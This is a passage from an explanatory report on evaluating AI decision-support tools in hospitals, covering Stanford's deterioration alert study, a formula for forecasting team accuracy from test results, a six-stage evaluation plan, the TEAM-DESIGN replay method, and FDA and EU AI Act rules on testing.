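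Stanford Hospital's warning system is closer to the nurse's software described at the start. It recalculates each patient's risk of deterioration every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the score reaches 65, it alerts the nurse and the doctor, who then meet and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,938 patients in four general medical units. Among patients near the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). An escalation was a call to the emergency response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

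That result depends on far fewer than 9,938 patients because the study, like the Virginia one, compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Only 963 patients were within seven points of the cutoff. When Gallo and colleagues widened the range beyond nine points, the confidence interval included zero. The study found no significant reduction in deaths.

Fewer escalations may also not mean that fewer patients deteriorated, because staff decide when to call the emergency team or move a patient to intensive care. If a nurse and a doctor have already met at the bedside, they may handle a problem themselves without calling the team. This could still be an improvement, but it is not the same as preventing deterioration.

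The hospital had previously tested the software alone on the records of 6,232 patients. At the chosen threshold, only about one alert in five was correct, and the software caught about one in five of the patients who deteriorated. A hospital might reasonably have rejected the software on the basis of this test, which left out the meeting and the checklist. Those may have produced much of the benefit, but the field study could not separate their effect from that of the alert.

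### How much carried over

In the table, "direction" means whether the test correctly predicted if the AI would help or harm, or if people would follow it. "Type of error" means whether people made the same kind of mistake in the test and in the field.

| Field | Test | Field evidence | Direction | Size | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Lay people with risk scores; simulations without judges | Imai and colleagues; Ben-Michael and colleagues; Stevenson and Doleac | No: decisions did not clearly improve | No: the large fall in crime did not appear | No: people did worse than the algorithm in tests, but the Dane County judge did better |
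| Child protection | Laboratory studies of automation bias | De-Arteaga and colleagues | Partly: workers used the scores but did not follow them blindly | Unknown: no shared measure | Partly: workers made up for low scores better than for high ones |
| Software | *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Becker and colleagues; METR | No in early 2025; probably yes with later tools | No: 56% less time in the test, 19% more in the first trial | Unknown: the comparison covers only time |
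| Clinics, language models | Goh and colleagues and the trial on managing patients | Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | Partly: records improved, but a benefit to patients is unproven | Unknown: the outcomes differ | Yes: clinicians made too little use of good advice |
| Hospital alerts | Software alone on past records | Gallo and colleagues | Unknown: the test did not include staff | Unknown | Unknown |

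## Designing an evaluation before deployment

A hospital can correct a test score for the mix of cases on its wards, but not for changes in how its staff behave. It therefore has to check the resulting forecast, preferably in stages, so that it can stop a bad project before any patient is at risk.

### From a test score to a forecast

The correction needs separate results for each type of case, such as cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong:

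expected deployment accuracy = sum over case types of (share in deployment × team accuracy in the test)

Take an invented patient-warning tool. Researchers want to see how nurses handle its errors, so they choose test cases in which the AI is right only half the time. Nurses make the correct decision in 90% of cases when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, or 65% overall. On the ward, the AI is right in 95% of cases, so the forecast is:

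0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

Unaided nurses are correct in 85% of ward cases. Their test score needs the same correction, because cases that mislead the AI are often hard for people too. Suppose unaided nurses are correct in 86% of the cases the AI gets right and 66% of those it gets wrong.

| | Test, AI right in 50% of cases | Ward, AI right in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 76% | 85% |
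| Nurses with the tool | 65% | 87.5% |
| Difference | −11 points | +2.5 points |

A hospital that compared the raw test scores would reject the tool as harmful, when the forecast is that it will help a little.

The formula assumes that accuracy within each type of case carries over from the test to the ward. This may be false because people behave differently. AI errors made up half the test but only 5% of ward cases, and people tend to check less when errors are rare. If nurses catch only 20% of the AI's errors on the ward, the results change as follows:

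| | Forecast | With fewer errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that nurses catch | 40% | 20% |
| Team accuracy | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| Uncaught AI errors, as a share of all cases | 3% | 4% |

Average accuracy falls by one point and is still higher than without the tool, but uncaught AI errors rise by a third. Even if nurses caught none of the AI's errors, average accuracy would be 85.5%, slightly above their unaided score. A hospital therefore needs a separate limit on uncaught errors. Suppose it decides in advance that they must not exceed 3.5% of cases.

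The assumption can also fail because the types are too broad. Suppose that 20 patients in every 1,000 deteriorate, and that the AI misses five of them and gives 45 false alerts. Nurses who dismiss 19 of the false alerts and notice one of the missed patients have caught 40% of the AI's errors, but four patients still go without help. If the test contained a different mix of missed patients and false alerts, its 40% would not carry over even if nurses behaved in exactly the same way. (A tool that never gave an alert would be right in 98% of these cases, which is another reason not to rely on average accuracy.)

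Splitting the cases into narrower types makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer test results for each type. With 200 decisions of each of the two original types, the margin of error on the forecast is about 4 points, which is too wide to show that the tool helps. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the cases where the AI is right, because they make up most of the ward's work. A test of 400 decisions with the same mix of cases as the ward would reduce the margin to about 3 points. But it would contain only 20 AI errors, and the margin on the share of errors that nurses catch would grow from 7 points to 21. These margins assume that every decision is independent, and the true ones would be wider if each nurse judged several cases.

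### Six stages

A hospital or developer can obtain the numbers for the formula gradually. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of evaluation. Developers would screen AI systems with cheap benchmarks, use surrogates for human teams to improve the design of the collaboration, and test systems with real participants as deployment approaches. Kulveit and colleagues accept that most new model versions do not need the third tier.

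The proposal uses the expensive tests where they matter most. But its third tier combines tests on prepared cases with live use, and the two can give very different results. The six stages below separate them and add a silent trial and monitoring.

| Stage | What it estimates in the formula | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone on past records | A first estimate of how often the AI is right | The AI is right too rarely to help, however staff use it |
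| Simulated users | Nothing reliably, though it can reveal faults | Dangerous advice that the developer cannot correct |
| Professionals on varied cases | Team accuracy within each type of case | The forecast shows no benefit, or too many uncaught errors |
| Silent trial | The share of each type in deployment, and unaided accuracy | The real shares remove the forecast benefit or break the error limit |
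| Small randomised live pilot | Team accuracy within each type at work | Uncaught errors break the limit, or patients come to harm |
| Monitoring | All the terms, as they change over time | Uncaught errors break the limit and the hospital cannot correct the cause |

#### AI alone

In the example, the tool raises nurses' accuracy by 4 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 26 points when the AI is wrong. It therefore helps on average only if the AI is right in more than 26 ÷ (26 + 4), or about 87%, of cases. The hospital has not yet tested its nurses, so it would have to take such figures from studies of similar tools.

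Testing a tool on past records cannot show whether nurses would act on its alerts, so a weak result should stop the project only if no sensible way of using the tool could make up for it. Stanford's warning system, for example, looked weak on past records, but the alert and the bedside meeting it triggered seem to have reduced escalations.

#### Simulated users

The hospital can skip this stage if the tool only produces a risk score, because there is no conversation to simulate. If the tool also includes a conversational feature, such as a chatbot that explains its alerts, a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations and look for dangerous answers.

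Good results with simulated nurses are not evidence that real nurses will catch the AI's errors. Kulveit and colleagues warn that language models standing in for people probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of real users. They recommend using such models only for screening and early design work.

#### Professionals on varied cases

This stage provides the 90% figure and the 40% catch rate. The cases should include the AI's real errors, and researchers should report the results for each type separately. They should also repeat the forecast with a lower catch rate to see how much the decision depends on it. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the catch rate can fall to 30% before the hospital exceeds its 3.5% limit, so a test result of 40% leaves some room for nurses to become less careful.

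In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends giving test participants the same training that real users will get, then waiting before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. The FDA considers an hour sometimes enough, but prefers a day or more when forgetting could itself be dangerous. Even then, the test cannot show how nurses will behave after months with the tool.

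#### Silent trial

The hospital can learn how often the AI is right on its own patients, and how many alerts nurses would receive, by running the tool on live data with the output hidden. It needs about 1,800 cases to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point. It may also find faults in the data, such as the false zeros that produced wrong risk scores in Allegheny County.

The trial also provides a baseline. Nurses still make every decision without the tool, so researchers can measure the nurses' accuracy separately on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

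The AI is hard to score because a correct warning looks like a false alert if staff treat the patient in time. Expert reviewers can correct some of these scoring errors by reading the patient's record, provided they do not see the AI's output first.

The hidden output also creates an ethical problem, because it may show that a patient is in danger when nobody on the ward has noticed. The hospital should decide beforehand how to respond. A senior nurse elsewhere could see only the highest scores and phone the ward when necessary. This protects patients, but the calls give the ward's nurses some help from the AI, so their unaided accuracy will look slightly too high.

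A silent trial gives no information about reliance, but its results can still be a reason to stop a project. If the AI is wrong in 7% of cases and nurses catch 40% of its errors, 4.2% of cases will have uncaught errors, which is over the limit.

#### Live pilot

The pilot is the hospital's first chance to check whether the accuracies measured in the test hold on the ward. The hospital should assign the tool at random to wards or shifts rather than to individual patients, because a nurse who gets alerts about some patients may check the others less.

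A small pilot can detect a fall in the catch rate much more easily than it can confirm a benefit. Researchers need about 42 AI errors, which means 840 cases with the tool, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%. They need about 3,000 cases in each group for the same chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. Both sample sizes will be higher if decisions by the same nurse or ward resemble each other.

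#### Monitoring

After deployment, the hospital usually has no comparison group, so it can see that uncaught errors are rising, but not how many patients would have been harmed without the tool. It also cannot assume that a more accurate update will help more. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would fail. A major update should therefore go through another silent trial, and another test with professionals if the updated AI makes different errors.

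### Checking the forecast term by term

The hospital should write down its forecast before the pilot starts, including each number in the formula. Otherwise two mistakes could cancel out without anyone noticing, as in this invented result:

| | Forecast | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 95% | 93% |
| Team correct when the AI is right | 90% | 91.5% |
| Team correct when the AI is wrong | 40% | 34% |
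| Team accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Uncaught AI errors, as a share of all cases | 3% | 4.6% |

The forecast of average accuracy was exactly right, but uncaught errors were about 50% more common than expected and well over the limit. The separate terms suggest two ways to reduce uncaught errors. The developer could try to make the AI more accurate, and the hospital could change the display or the training so that nurses question the AI more often.

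### Which comparisons to run

In the example, the team's accuracy of 87.5% is higher than the nurses' 85% but lower than the AI's 95%, so the hospital might ask whether alerts should summon the emergency team automatically. Once the tool is in use, though, the hospital sees only what the team does, not what the nurses or the AI would have done alone.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose a method called TEAM-DESIGN for filling this gap. An organisation repeats some of its cases with only the person or only the AI, which they call a replay. Replays cost money and staff time, so the method gives every case two probabilities, one for a human-only replay and one for an AI-only replay. For each kind of replay, leaving aside upper and lower limits:

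replay probability ∝ √(unpredictability ÷ (margin² × cost))

Unpredictability is how poorly the organisation can predict the result of the replay from what it already knows about the case. The margin is how far the team's estimated advantage exceeds the minimum required. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the method sets the constant for each comparison to keep the total within budget. All else equal, a case whose result is four times as unpredictable is twice as likely to get a replay, and one that costs 25 times as much is one-fifth as likely. The organisation estimates the unpredictability and the margin from a small set of cases handled in all three ways.

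The replayed cases then represent those that were not replayed. Suppose the team was correct in a case where the organisation had predicted an 80% chance that the nurse alone would be correct. Without a replay, the estimated gain from the tool is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Now suppose the case had a one-in-five chance of being replayed, and in the replay the nurse alone gets it wrong. The method multiplies the prediction error of 0.8 by five, because one in five such cases is replayed, and adds the result to the 0.2, which gives 4.2. Over many such cases, the average estimate is 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, which is the true gain.

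Khosravi and Huo also show why it matters to compare the team with both the human alone and the AI alone. They re-analysed two published datasets on chest X-rays and melanoma, covering six settings and 8,723 judgements. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone, although two of the gains over clinicians alone could be due to chance. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, programmers with an AI agent solved 31% of the problems, compared with 19% for programmers alone and under 1% for the agent alone.

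TEAM-DESIGN works best when one of the two comparisons is much harder to settle than the other. In 77% of simulations of that situation, it correctly found that the team beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores the margin. When the comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method (39% against 44%). It also can't make up for having very little data. In a test based on the chest X-ray data, with replays for a fifth of the cases, its typical error was about as large as the advantage it was meant to measure.

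This method also suits images and code better than bedside care, because a nurse cannot reassess a patient as they were before treatment. A second nurse could judge the patient's record as it stood at the time, but that is a vignette test, with the same weaknesses as any other. A randomised pilot is a better way to learn what nurses do without a warning tool.

### What American regulators accept

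The FDA accepts simulated use as the normal way to show that people can operate a medical device safely. It recommends testing in actual use when the real setting is too complicated or poorly understood to simulate. One of its examples is a home dialysis machine, because a test in a conference room may not show how people use the machine at home. The FDA says simulated tests should still come first, to make reasonably sure the device is safe enough to test in actual use. It also warns that participants in clinical studies usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

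Researchers use these tests mainly to find design faults. They watch for mistakes on important tasks, interview the participants and look for the causes. A nurse could operate a warning tool perfectly in such a test and still follow a wrong risk score, so passing the test does not show how many AI errors nurses will catch.

FDA issued a revised version of the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the revision has new definitions and drops the recommended outline for the manufacturer's report, but leaves the central framework unchanged. Separate guidance that FDA (2026) announced in May now covers what manufacturers should submit. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, a device with critical tasks no longer automatically requires data from these tests. The manufacturer also considers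 how long people have used the interface, how complex it is and whether existing safeguards are adequate. A hospital therefore cannot assume that FDA has seen a test with users.

FDA has separate guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), on reader studies of software that marks possible disease on medical images. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society, these studies should include readings with and without the software, and enriched test sets are useful if researchers design them carefully to avoid bias. One company's FDA filing, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a reader study with 190 dental X-rays that showed a lesion and 189 that did not. A dental practice could put separate results for the two groups into the reweighting formula, but it could learn little about ordinary patients from the overall accuracy.

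Some software may not need FDA review. The agency revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis is still subject to FDA oversight, according to the American College of Radiology. But an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* says some risk predictions that the FDA would previously have regulated may now be exempt. If a tool is exempt, the hospital's own evaluation may be the only independent one.

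### What the European Union requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Developers must also enable the people overseeing these systems to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this requirement. But a nurse who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong score, and the article doesn't specify a test of whether oversight works or a maximum rate of uncaught errors.

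These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with later updates.

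Article 60, on testing high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The July regulation extended it to AI in products such as medical devices, though the existing laws on testing those products still apply. The main conditions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act:

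- The national authority must approve a testing plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved only where national law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere the developer still needs an authorisation.
- The test can last six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. There is a limited exception for law enforcement.
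- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's output.
- The developer must report serious incidents and is liable for any damage.

These conditions protect people, but they limit what a pilot can show. A nurse who handles 500 cases in six months with the invented tool would encounter about 25 AI errors, and only two or three of those would be missed patients. That is too few to show whether the nurse has become complacent. Participants also know they are in a test, which may make them more careful. Article 60 covers testing before a product goes on the market, so it generally does not apply when a hospital buys a finished product and pilots it on its own wards.

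### Guidance on reporting and field testing

DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for small, early trials of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers following it should report how users and the AI agreed or disagreed, how users' performance changed as they learned, and what errors occurred. Another hospital could use those details to fill in several terms of the formula. The guideline sets no minimum standard for the results, so a trial can follow it fully and still show that a tool is unsafe.

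The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in 2024. It combines tests of the model alone, red-teaming (in which people try to make the system fail) and field testing with ordinary users. The applications in its pilot included a meal planner and a tool for discussing television series without giving away the plot. The programme could help develop better methods, but a hospital cannot learn from results for a meal planner whether its nurses can catch a wrong risk score.

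### Objections to live testing

Testing with people is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that getting ethical approval and recruiting and coordinating participants could slow AI development, but they argue that shared platforms and outside recruitment firms could reduce the cost. Their example is LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots. These options suit early tests better than live pilots, because volunteers cannot staff a hospital ward. A better argument for pilots is that the hospital already pays its nurses and keeps records, so the extra cost is mostly for random assignment and expert review of several hundred cases.

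AI also changes so quickly that a system may be out of date before a trial ends. The trial is still useful if the next version makes similar errors, because the hospital can update the shares with a silent trial and reuse what it learned about its nurses. The trial is much less useful if the new version makes very different errors, because nurses may no longer recognise when to doubt it.

The main ethical objection to a pilot is that it exposes patients to a tool that nobody has shown to be safe. Compared with introducing the tool to all patients at once, however, a pilot exposes fewer patients and provides a comparison group that can reveal harm. This argument applies only if the hospital would otherwise deploy the tool, and it does not justify piloting a tool that failed an earlier stage.

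With a forecast of 87.5% and a margin of error of 4 points, the hospital does not know whether patients in the comparison group are missing out on a helpful tool. To reassure anyone who objects to withholding it, the hospital can also introduce the tool one ward at a time in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it unless the early results are bad.

Consent is harder to deal with. Very ill patients may be unable to give it, and excluding them would remove many of the cases that matter most. Nurses may find it difficult to refuse when their employer is running the trial. The hospital can have someone from outside the ward ask nurses for consent and promise not to use the results in appraisals, but some will probably still feel they have no choice.
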